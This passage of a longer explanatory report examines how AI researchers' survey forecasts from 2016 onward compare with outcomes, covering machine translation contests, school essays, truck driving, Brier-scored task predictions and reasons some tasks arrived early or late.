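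But the changes behind that average varied widely between tasks, so researchers do not seem to have simply repeated the same number of years in 2019 as in 2016. Eight of the 18 tasks had a median of exactly ten years in 2016, and only one of them, writing simple Python code, was still at ten in 2019. The median fell from 10 years to 3 for imitating a voice actor, from 10 to 4 for playing Atari games, and from 35 to 12.5 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. For folding laundry, it rose from 5.5 years to 10. Most of these questions had only 10 to 26 answers, so some of the changes must be due to chance.

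### Or did they learn something?

The rival explanation is that the dates slipped because respondents saw AI progress more slowly than they had expected and revised their forecasts, as careful forecasters should. Someone who in 2016 expected driverless trucks soon, and then watched the technology struggle for six years, would have good reason to give a later date in 2022.

In each survey, researchers said whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share choosing the second half fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, while the share choosing the first rose from 10% to 18%. Most researchers still saw progress speeding up, but fewer than before, which fits with the later dates they gave for most tasks.

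The changes in the task dates after ChatGPT also look like learning, because they were largest where AI had visibly improved. Among people who had to name years, the average wait for a bestseller fell by 6.1 years between 2022 and 2023, and the wait for good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by 5 years. The wait for folding laundry fell by less than a year, and the waits for assembling Lego and driving trucks did not fall at all. A little over a year had passed, so a respondent who kept to the same date would have shortened the wait by about that much. There were exceptions, such as the wait for a robot that can outrun people over 5 kilometres, which fell by 3.5 years even though chatbots have little to do with running.

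The average predicted wait for AI to perform surgery fell by 5.9 years, about as much as for writing a bestseller, though from a much more distant date. That is a bigger drop than a simple split between language tasks and physical work would suggest. The estimate is very uncertain, and the drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 11 years. For retail selling, the predicted wait fell by 3.5 years, and the evidence of a real change is stronger.

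The poker forecasts suggest that respondents' learning was limited. The survey method could not produce past dates in 2022 or 2023, but respondents who knew that a program had beaten the best players could have answered that this was already possible or nearly certain. Most respondents don't work on games, and many of them may have missed the news. When people give new dates for things that have already happened, their answers partly reflect what they have heard about.

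### Asking the same people again

Each new survey reaches mostly new people, so a change in the average date doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The field has grown quickly, and newcomers may have different views from people who entered it a decade earlier. The best evidence on whether individuals changed their minds comes from a small sample, the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues could trace from 2016 to 2019.

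As a group, the repeat respondents moved their date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, while the new respondents in 2019 gave a date close to the one from 2016. That is a delay of 14 years in a little over three, far more than Platt's law predicts. Most of it came from the 22 people asked for probabilities, whose median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The figure would have stayed at 22% if they had thought HLMI was still as far away as before, and it should have risen slightly if they had kept to the same date, because the 40 years now ended later. The 27 people asked for years moved their date earlier. Their median wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, a drop of about twice the time that had passed.

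These results don't fit either explanation well. The overall change was not statistically significant, and the groups had only 22 and 27 people, so a few who answered carelessly or had forgotten their earlier views could have produced it. The same people also forecast some of the tasks again, and those who named years gave longer waits in 2019 than in 2016. They may have grown more pessimistic, but the question had also changed from when a task would be feasible to when it would be publicly achieved.

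A better test would ask the same several hundred people identically worded questions every year or two. Under Platt's law, their predicted waits would stay roughly constant for every task, whatever happened between surveys. If they were learning, the waits would shrink quickly for tasks where AI had advanced and lengthen where it had stalled, and those who followed an area closely would change their answers first. Asking which tasks they think AI can already do would also help separate forecasts about the future from ignorance of past results.

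Outcomes offer another test of whether researchers are learning or repeating the same number of years in each survey, because only learning should make their forecasts more accurate. For tasks whose predicted dates have since passed, the 2022 answers can be compared with those from 2016. It is too early to do this for surgeons and retail salespeople, though later, larger surveys moved the date back from 2053 for surgeons and from 2031 for retail salespeople.

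## Did translation, school essays and truck driving arrive on time?

Three of the six headline dates have arrived or are about to. The translation forecast came true on time, because by 2024 AI could translate most popular languages at least as well as a bilingual amateur. The school-essay forecast for 2026 has probably come true too, if "plagiarism detectors" means software that looks for copied text. The truck-driving forecast runs to the end of 2027, but AI probably won't meet its much harder standard by then.

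### Translation against professionals

The translation milestone in the 2016 survey required only the skill of a bilingual amateur, but the best evidence comes from comparing machines with professional translators, a harder test.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs this contest every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 round, which had 60 systems. Research teams and companies entered 36 of them, and the organisers added 24 large language models and online translation services. People scored about 20 of the best systems in each of 16 language pairs. In 15 of the pairs, they also scored a professional's translation of the same texts.

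The organisers tried to choose difficult texts. For English, they used opinion pieces instead of plain news reports, along with social-media threads, two chapters of an amateur story and automatic transcripts of YouTube clips. The articles, posts and story dated from February to April 2025, which reduced the chance that the systems had been trained on them. A program then estimated how hard each document would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest articles, posts and clips.

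In most pairs, annotators marked every error as minor or major and then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. The table shows ten of the results. Different people scored different pairs, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Translation | Best machine | Its score | Professional's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 |
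| English to Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| English to Serbian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 88.7 |
| English to Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Czech to German | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 82.8 |

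Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the professional translator in ten of the 15 language pairs. The professional alone ranked first in the other five: the four in the table and Japanese to Chinese. In English to Korean, the professional and the two best machines were too close to rank.

The survey question named Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult languages. Machines beat the professional in Czech and Chinese, and ten systems did so in Chinese. In Egyptian Arabic the best machine came within 1.5 points of the professional, but Gemini scored only 60.6. One problem was that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian Arabic. That is a mistake in this contest, but it matters less for a forecast that said only "Arabic".

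A machine that loses to a professional translator may still beat an amateur. That seems likely in Japanese, where the gap was 3.4 points, but less certain in Icelandic, where it was almost ten. However, few people would count Icelandic among the most popular languages.

The contest took place a year after the forecast date, but it still supports a verdict of "on time", because the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory was within a year of doing it. The systems translated these texts between April 2025, when the newest of them appeared, and the conference in early November, so a leading laboratory must have been less than a year from this level by November 2024 at the latest. AI probably reached the survey's standard earlier, because that standard was only amateur translation and the contest used professionals, but the 2025 results can't show how much earlier.

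### How far to trust the scores

The professional translations were a weaker standard of comparison than the word "professional" suggests. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations may have contained errors and were checked less thoroughly than a sworn translation or a published novel would be. The annotators may also have had their own preferences about style.

Annotators often disagreed about the same passages. The correlation between their scores, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, compared with 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Czech had only one annotator, so agreement can't be measured. Averaging over hundreds of passages removes some of this noise, but a lead of two or three points in a single language is still weak evidence.

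A researcher with experience of human translation rechecked the Serbian results and found worse problems. Annotators had failed to flag nonexistent words, marked correct passages as wrong, and heavily penalised some translations for using the Latin alphabet when the task asked for Cyrillic. The researcher then rescored nine versions of each of 40 documents. Gemini still clearly beat the human translator, with a higher score and fewer errors. The human did slightly better on style, with about 4.2% of words in passages the researcher considered exceptionally idiomatic, against about 3.5% for Gemini.

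One of Gemini's ten good results, in the Kenyan language Maasai, means very little. Gemini scored 9.8 and the professional 9.6, and systems often produced Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable. But because the professional also scored below ten, there may be a problem with the reference translation or the scoring, and the Maasai annotators agreed even less than the Chinese ones.

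The contest also scored no translations into English and left out popular languages such as Spanish, French and Portuguese. The organisers had only automatic scores for 15 more language pairs, including English to Hindi, Bengali and Turkish, and such scores proved unreliable in the pairs that people also judged. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one of those pairs, but human annotators usually preferred Gemini. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this was because Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used similar scoring programs to train it. For the 2026 round, WMT planned to have people evaluate nearly every system, so that automatic scores would no longer decide which ones they saw.

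Even with these gaps, the verdict on translation is fairly safe. The annotators were imperfect, but there is no obvious reason why they would have favoured machines in so many languages. The machines also exceeded the survey's standard by a large margin, because that standard was only the level of an amateur.

### Where machine translation still fails

The forecast covered "most types of text", but the 2025 contest tested only some of them. The organisers chose material that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which left out medicine, law and patents. In separate tests of particular weaknesses, even the best systems had trouble with specialised terms, non-standard writing and grammatical gender in some languages.

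Stories received the highest scores and speech the lowest. In Japanese, for example, the best scores were 98.4 for the story and 86.3 for speech. The speech results matter little here, because the survey asked about text and most of the difficulty with speech probably came from errors in the automatic transcripts. The story scores are probably too high, because the organisers had too few stories to select only the hardest, and annotators who look for errors can give high marks to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

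Old technical writing is harder to translate. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts in ancient Greek assessed three commercial language models' translations of Galen, a physician of the Roman period. In some passages critical errors were common even when the rest of the translation was adequate. The study recommends checking the names of substances, body parts and diseases against other scholarship. These errors don't count against the forecast, because ancient Greek is not a popular language. But a reader who doesn't know Greek couldn't spot them.

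AI systems also still make translation errors in modern languages. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that current systems get wrong. Contributors had to find a sentence, image or clip that at least eight of ten systems mistranslated, write a correct translation, and write one or more rules that a good translation must follow. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech with a word for female nurses, although the nurses must be men to hold that record.

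On 911 of the hardest written examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about a third of the time. Google Translate did so 1% to 4% of the time, depending on which language model checked the answers. The human translations nearly always passed, but only because contributors could not submit an example unless their own translation passed.

These results do not refute the forecast, even though a bilingual amateur would probably notice that the nurses are men. The contributors were looking for failures, and on average they tried ten translations before they had a valid example. Zouhar and colleagues say that the benchmark does not estimate the quality a typical user gets.

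Another of their experiments shows how easily people overlook such mistakes. They asked 22 people fluent in the relevant languages to score a sample of the translations, first without the rules and then with them.

| What the annotators saw | Human translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 81.4 | 77.0 |
| The rules for each example | 90.8 | 68.1 |

People had chosen the sentences because machines fail on them. Before the annotators saw the rules, they scored the machine translation only four points below the human one. After they saw the rules, they scored it almost 23 points below. Some of that increase may come from annotators accepting the contributor's view of what matters, because the same person wrote the rules and the human translation.

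The models were usually capable of translating these sentences correctly but failed to detect the difficulty. The average pass rate for a group of models rose from 7% to 90% when Zouhar and colleagues gave them the rules in advance, but only to 13% when the models had to write their own rules first.

This may explain why, as Zouhar and colleagues note, some researchers claim "layman human parity" for widely used languages while the public still considers machine translation unreliable. A system can match an amateur on average and still occasionally make a mistake that no amateur would make, and one bad mistake may be enough to lose a user's trust. The survey asked about almost exactly this kind of parity, translation "about as good" as an amateur's, so an occasional strange error does not make the forecast wrong.

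### School essays and two kinds of detector

The essay forecast required AI to write essays that would earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. Grace and colleagues gave the example question "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?" The condition about plagiarism detectors is now ambiguous because schools use two kinds of software. A plagiarism detector compares an essay with a collection of web pages, publications and earlier student work, and highlights passages that match. An AI-text detector uses patterns in the wording to estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote the text.

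The 2016 respondents almost certainly had the first kind in mind. Copying from the internet was the familiar problem then, and a program that stitched essays together from existing sentences would have been caught. A modern language model composes new sentences. It sometimes repeats text that was common in its training data, but an ordinary essay should contain few long matches. On this reading the condition is easy to meet, and whether the forecast came true depends on the grades.

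Chatbots can answer the whaling question in clear, well-organised prose. The subject suits them because people have written a great deal about both whaling and industrialisation. Earning high grades is harder than writing fluently, though, and the only convincing test is to have history teachers mark a mix of machine and pupil essays without knowing which is which. They should be teachers who normally mark such work, since a university historian may expect more than the question requires.

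Language models would be poor substitutes for the teachers. In the translation benchmark, Zouhar and colleagues asked six models for a general quality score without giving them the rules. All six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones, on examples where Gemini had failed more than half the time. Models that mark essays could similarly overrate fluent writing that contains a serious mistake.

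Teachers may miss mistakes too, as the annotators did before they saw the rules. A teacher marking thirty essays may not check an invented date or a doubtful claim about the price of whale oil. That makes the forecast easier to fulfil, since it was about the grade an essay would receive, not whether the essay deserved it.

The forecast has probably come true by 2026, if plagiarism means copying. It may have come true several years early. To find the year, examiners would have to blind-mark essays written by successive models, with enough essays to distinguish high grades from respectable ones.

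If the condition includes AI-text detectors, the answer is less clear, because the same essay could pass in one school and fail in another. A school that worries about accusing innocent pupils will act only on very high detector scores and let more machine essays through. A stricter school will catch more of them but also wrongly accuse more pupils.

The survey's idea of feasibility also makes this version easier, because a leading laboratory could train a model to get past a particular detector. This might work as it did in the translation contest, where developers seem to have raised their automatic scores by training on similar scoring programs. But the detector's makers could then retrain it on the new essays. A claim that AI can pass AI-text detectors therefore needs to specify the detector and the date, which the 2016 question didn't.

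### Truck driving

It will not be possible to make a final judgment on the truck-driving forecast until the end of 2027. For the forecast to be right, unaided machines must by then be able to do the driver's whole job better and more cheaply than people. A truck that drives itself along a motorway between two depots would meet only part of that standard.

Suppose a driver spends eight hours of a ten-hour delivery on the motorway and the other two inspecting the truck, coupling the trailer, securing the load, driving through city streets and dealing with the customer. A machine that drives only on the motorway would take over 80% of the hours, which might be worth a lot of money to a freight company. But it wouldn't automate the occupation, because someone would still have to do the rest.

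The word "unaided" also makes it harder to say that truck driving has arrived. A truck has help if an observer sits in the cab to take over in an emergency, or if control-room staff tell it what to do when it meets an accident or confusing roadworks. An observer who never has to act counts less against the truck, because the survey question was about capability and the company may keep the observer only to satisfy a regulator or a partner. To judge such a case, we would need to know how often the observer took over and what would have happened otherwise.

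It would take a very long time to show that machines drive better on the measure that matters most, fatal crashes, because these are rare. If human drivers have a fatal crash at a rate of r per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous machine has none in N miles is about

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−rN)

A fleet that averages r fatal crashes per mile has about a 5% chance of driving N miles without one when rN is 3. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 50 million miles, a driverless fleet would therefore need about 150 million miles without one before anybody could be 95% confident that it was safer. A hundred trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year would take 15 years to drive that far. Minor crashes and near misses are more common and provide evidence sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to the worst accidents. The miles also have to be comparable, since dry motorways in daylight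 are easier than the full range of conditions people drive in.

Cost is easier to measure but also easy to get wrong. The saving on a driver's wages has to cover the sensors and computers, the control room, and the people who do the remaining work at each end. A company could report a lower cost per motorway mile and still spend more on the complete delivery. A subsidised trial price doesn't show what the service cost the company to provide.

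The forecast will most likely prove too early. To meet it, machines would need to be able to do the driving, the handling and the paperwork, in all the conditions that drivers face, and for less money. By 2022, the researchers no longer expected this on schedule. Even at the end of 2027, though, it will be hard to say firmly that the forecast was wrong, because it concerns what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them.

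### Why the written tasks came first

Part of the explanation is surely that AI improved faster with language than with physical work. But the survey also set a more lenient standard for the written tasks, since AI didn't have to meet a cost condition or do everything that a job involves.

Mistakes are also easier to fix in translation and school essays than in driving. A translator or pupil who uses AI can read the result, correct it or ask for another version. A truck driver can do the same with some tasks, such as paperwork, but can't undo a collision.

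The results for translation and truck driving might have looked closer if the survey had asked about truck driving as a narrow task and translation as a whole occupation. A forecast of when AI could drive a loaded truck between two depots on a clear motorway would be much nearer to coming true. The success of Gemini and its rivals would not be enough to fulfil a forecast for the occupation of translator, because machines would also have to handle contracts, medical records and poetry, and correctly translate the occasional sentence about two male nurses, without a human translator to check their work.

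## How accurate were the 2016 forecasts across all 32 tasks?

By early 2023, AI could do about as many of the survey's 32 tasks as the 2016 respondents had expected, and in late 2026 the total was still close to their forecast. But they were much worse at predicting which tasks these would be. AI reached the top level in a university mathematics contest about 25 years earlier than they had predicted. They also expected a program to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2019, but apparently nobody has yet shown one that can.

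Grace and colleagues hoped to see the forecasts checked against outcomes, which would soon be possible because many of the predicted dates fell within ten years. They knew that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found political experts to be worse forecasters than crude statistical extrapolation. But they thought AI might be easier to predict than politics, because progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods even when single breakthroughs are not.

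### How to score a probability

A Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared gap between that number and the stated probability. Suppose a forecaster gives two events a 90% chance each, and only the first one happens:

First event: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
Second event: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

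The forecaster's score is the average, 0.41, and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot, as the second forecast shows.

### Ten tasks done, about nine expected

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that AI could do ten of the 32 tasks about six and a half years after the survey. He gave a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15 because many verdicts were debatable. He estimated from the respondents' probabilities that they had expected about nine by then.

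He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the fixed-years questions asked about dates that had not yet come. Under the survey's definition, a task counts as "feasible" up to a year before a laboratory does it, so he compared what AI companies had publicly shown by February 2023 with the forecasts for February 2022, 5.5 years after the survey.

The median answers gave three dates for each task, which Levermore converted into a single probability at 5.5 years. He rounded down to the probability for the latest date that had passed. For example, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so Levermore entered 10%. If the 10% date was still in the future, he rounded up to 10%. The table shows how his verdicts produce the score.

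| Probability after rounding | Number of tasks | Tasks done | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 6.80, an average of 0.21 across the 32 tasks. Most of the total comes from the six tasks that AI had done although Levermore had entered only 10% for them.

He originally published a score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain a game-playing program's moves, which left the number of completed tasks at ten. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is done. The other change raised the score to 0.21. He left the high-school essay as not done. If he had counted it, the score would have been 0.24, barely better than forecasting 50% for every task.

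Levermore's rounding seems to have made little difference to the score, though he thought it treated the respondents unfairly because it ignored the probability that builds up between two dates. If we draw straight lines between each task's three dates and read off the probability at 5.5 years, the score is about 0.22. The higher probabilities improve the score on tasks that AI had done but worsen it on the others, such as Angry Birds, where the forecast rises from 50% to 80%.

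He moved all the respondents' dates earlier or later and scored the results to see whether the respondents had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. He also shuffled the dates at random among the tasks.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All waits 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) |
| All waits 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 |
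| All waits 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| All waits 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The respondents' forecasts did better than any of the altered versions. Levermore concluded that the respondents had been about right on the general speed of progress and had some idea which areas would advance fastest. He said he wrote the post quickly, and his evidence for the second conclusion is weak because he shuffled the dates only once, and that shuffle happened to score badly. With his verdicts and rounding, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

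Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be done, but had no idea which, would give each task a 28% chance and score about 0.22. The respondents scored 0.21, so their opinions about particular tasks barely improved on a good guess about the total.

### The same questions six years later

Alexander also graded the survey in 2023, but by dates instead of probabilities. He compared the year AI first managed each task with the year by which the median respondent had given it an even chance. By his count, the 2016 respondents had expected six tasks too early and six too late. His table, read strictly, has eight that they expected too early, though some were only about a year out. The respondents had given a 90% chance to only one task that AI failed to manage on time, which was beating people at Angry Birds. Their median date for the high-school essay was 2023, which he considered exactly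 right.

He was impressed until he looked at the 2022 survey, in which a mostly new group answered the same questions. By his count, AI had done nine of the tasks by 2023, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that soon.

The 2022 respondents gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. They didn't expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, though the poker program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019. They predicted that AI would write simple Python code and sort images into unfamiliar classes in 2025, but Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

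The comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 respondents. Their earliest date for any task was 2024, so when Alexander graded them in 2023, none of their forecasts could yet have proved too early, and any task AI had already done counted as a forecast that was too late. But this doesn't explain why AI had done eight tasks before their 10% dates barely a year after the survey. If the probabilities had been accurate, AI should only ever have done about three of the 32 tasks that early.

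Alexander also scored two tasks inconsistently. In his table for 2016, he counts AI as able to transcribe accented speech and to film a scene from a new angle, but in his table for 2022, he marks both as not done. If he had marked them as done in both tables, the 2022 respondents' predictions would have been too late on all 11 tasks.

### Were these trick questions?

In their defence, the 2022 respondents may have misread the questions, because people don't expect a survey about the future to ask about something that happened three years ago. A respondent who remembered Pluribus might have assumed the organisers meant something harder and given a date for that. A few answered zero years, but others may have lacked the confidence to do so.

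Alexander found a way to test this. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and his judges decided that it could do five tasks that no earlier system had done. Respondents therefore had no reason to suspect a hidden meaning in the questions about those tasks. The right answer was close to zero years under the survey's definition of "feasible", since OpenAI was evidently less than a year from doing them. The median answers were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years, similar to those for other hard tasks.

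So the respondents made large errors even where they had no reason to misread the question. Some may have misread the poker question, but there is no need to assume that they did. The test was hard, though, because most respondents had no access to OpenAI's unreleased work. Even someone well informed about published research might not have known that ChatGPT was about to appear.

Alexander also compared the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to do the tasks with the actual order. The correlation was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. They again expected Angry Birds to come first. He explains the results of both surveys with an idea close to Platt's law, that respondents gave moderately hard tasks about five to ten years each time. This happened to work in 2016 but failed in 2022.

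The 2022 respondents did worse on some tasks, but their changes to two mathematics forecasts now look like big improvements, though Alexander couldn't have known that in 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by 2027, while the median date in 2016 had been 2051. For research mathematics, they moved the date from 2066 to 2037.

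### The tasks in late 2026

Grace and colleagues reported that 20 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, but apparently nobody has published a full regrading since Levermore and Alexander. The table is an unofficial tally of 12 tasks, based on public evidence up to October 2026. Its forecast years come from the survey's aggregate forecasts, not the medians that Levermore and Alexander used. "Not shown" means there is no good public evidence of success, though a leading laboratory might still be able to do the task.

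| Task | Forecast year | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2019 | No program had done it by 2023, and there is no well-known result since | Not shown |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, though not in the tournament itself | Met on time |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the champions | Not shown |
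| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | Companies have released videos of robots folding clothes, but no independent race against shop staff | Not shown |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Language models could do it by 2021, after training on similar programs | Met early |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | Robots have built simple brick models, but not any set a person might buy | Not shown |
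| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | Synthetic voices often fool ordinary listeners, but the question specified an expert | Probably met |
| Produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | Music generators imitate many styles well, but there is no convincing blind test with experienced listeners | Plausible, unverified |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | An AI-generated country song topped a Billboard download chart in 2025, with far fewer sales than a Top 40 hit | Plausible, unverified |
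| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | A humanoid robot reportedly ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes in April 2026 | Claimed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, against 90 for the best human | Almost certainly met |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose them too | 2059 | An announcement in September 2026 of an AI-generated solution to a famous problem | Claimed |

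The forecasts were furthest off on the two mathematics tasks. In 2025, AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, though *hurtling through 2026*, a forum post about AI forecasts, notes that none of them solved problem 6. The Putnam result from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, followed late that year. The company ran the test itself, without the time limit that students face, but the survey question didn't mention one, and DeepSeek's model beat the best student by a wide margin.

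The claim about research mathematics is newer and harder to judge. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey of young mathematicians, mentions a September announcement of an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Specialists need time to check a proof of that importance. Even a correct proof wouldn't fully meet the 2016 survey's description, because people posed the problem, and machines must come up with the theorems themselves and do such work routinely. But the forecast date is 2059, and machines already seem close.

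The running claim would also put AI ahead of schedule. A 50-minute half-marathon is a pace of just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, which is faster than any human has run 5 kilometres. The robot ran on city roads, as the question required, but it has not yet run a timed 5-kilometre race under rules that an athletics official would accept.

For music, the survey required only a song "good enough" for the Top 40. A chart position is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a good song can fail without promotion and a poor one can sell because people are curious about how it was made. It is also hard to know how much a person contributed. The question required the system to produce the complete song as an audio file, and a musician who picks the best of 200 attempts and rewrites the words has done part of the work. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave AI at least an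 even chance of producing, by 2028, a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one.

Whether the StarCraft task was feasible by 2022 depends on how its wording is read. A program had to beat the best players at least half the time, using only a video of the screen. Google DeepMind's AlphaStar received information about the game in a more convenient form. Its developers also limited how fast it could act, because winning by clicking at superhuman speed isn't very interesting. Without that limit it might have beaten the champions, so someone could reasonably argue that the task was feasible by then.

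The Python verdict is open to a different objection. The organisers asked respondents to assume that the system had only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but language models had been trained on many sorting programs. If the condition covers training as well as the request, the models clearly did not meet it.

### The right number, but the wrong tasks

Seven of the 12 tasks in the table had forecast dates that have already passed, and AI has done or probably done three of them. The other five had dates from 2027 to 2059, and there is already at least a plausible case that AI has done each of them. The forecasts therefore got the order of these 12 tasks more wrong than right.

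The forecasts look more accurate across the full list, because it has more tasks that involve language. Of the 20 tasks the respondents expected within ten years, AI has done or probably done 11. These include translating, writing school essays, transcribing speech and answering three kinds of factual question. The other nine are four computer-game tasks, the laundry and LEGO tasks, telephone banking, recognising an object from a single picture, and learning to translate a language from subtitled films. Some of the nine may have been graded too harshly. For instance, both graders marked the main Atari task as not done, but DeepMind reported in 2020 that its program Agent57 had beaten a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set.

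AI has also done three of the 12 tasks that the respondents expected later: the Putnam competition, explaining a program's moves in a game, and filming a scene from a new angle. The count rises to seven if we include the two songs, the race and the research mathematics. The total is therefore 14 to 18 of the 32 tasks. If we again draw straight lines between the median dates from 2016, the respondents expected about 18 by mid-2026. As in 2023, they were close on the total, or perhaps slightly too optimistic.

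### What the experts said about Go

The survey's Go question named both AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the champion it had beaten in March 2016, before the survey opened in May. People are therefore mistaken when they say, as they often do, that the experts thought a machine was more than a decade from beating the best Go players and that AlphaGo then did it almost at once.

The Go question limited a program to as many practice games as a human champion has played, about 1/2,000 of the number AlphaGo played. The forecast was therefore about how quickly a machine can learn from limited experience, not how well it can eventually play.

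One task was for AI to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The aggregate forecast was about 2034, although the median among people asked to name years was only 8.5 years away. Both graders marked the task as not done in 2023, and the strongest Go programs still rely on huge numbers of practice games. The forecast may turn out to be wrong, but AlphaGo's victory doesn't count against it, because AlphaGo trained on far more games than a human plays.

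### Why some tasks came early and others late

In 2023 Levermore thought AI had advanced faster than the respondents expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Most of that pattern has lasted, and no single cause explains all of it. Mathematics is now the clearest case of faster progress than expected.

Robots have had much less data to learn from than language models. Developers could train language models on an enormous amount of existing text, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel and do as they fold a shirt or press two bricks together. Companies have to collect this data in real time, with real robots or with people guiding them. Simulation helps more with running than with folding, because a stiff body on hard ground is easier to model than a crumpled shirt. A simulated robot can practise running for the equivalent of years in a short time. This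 would explain why a robot may already have outrun people while the laundry task, which the respondents expected six years sooner, is still open.

AI probably hasn't mastered Angry Birds because few leading laboratories care about the game. After DeepMind's successes with Go and StarCraft, another victory in a computer game would have brought little money or prestige. Lack of data can't be the reason, since a program can play as often as its developers like. Laboratories probably also have little interest in Go with limited practice, because a program can easily play more games against itself.

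The organisers meant the word "feasible" to remove this problem, but graders can see only what laboratories have done, so they can't tell an untried task from an impossible one. Levermore accepts that his count is probably too low as a result. If we counted Angry Birds and the other neglected games as feasible, the respondents would look less optimistic about games and more pessimistic about AI as a whole. Lack of effort is a much weaker explanation for laundry, which several robotics companies have worked on because many people would pay for a machine that does it.

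Language models account for most of the tasks that came early. One kind of system learned to answer questions, write code and explain chess moves, but the respondents had to judge each task separately and may have imagined that each would need its own research project. Four of the ten tasks that Levermore counted as done are things a chatbot does. Two involve answering factual questions, one involves answering questions with no settled answer, and one involves explaining a program's moves. If good chatbots had arrived two years later, he might have counted six tasks done when nine were expected, and concluded that the respondents were too optimistic.

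This makes the respondents' success with the total less impressive. A single advance in language models decided many of the 32 forecasts at once, and a single advance in robot hands might decide several more. The survey is therefore closer to a test with a handful of independent questions, on which a forecaster can easily do well by luck. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She defends them as rough estimates from fairly well-informed people, and argues that policymakers would otherwise rely on unstated guesses.

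The 2016 respondents also seem to have ranked many tasks by how hard people find them. They put publishable theorems and the Putnam competition near the end, and Angry Birds and laundry near the beginning. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that adult reasoning is often easier for machines than the perception and movement of a small child. AI researchers had long known this, yet the respondents expected AI to fold laundry 28 years before it could match the best students in the Putnam. Mathematics also suits machines because a computer can check many answers automatically, which gives the system feedback on its mistakes.

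## How close is AI to working as a surgeon?

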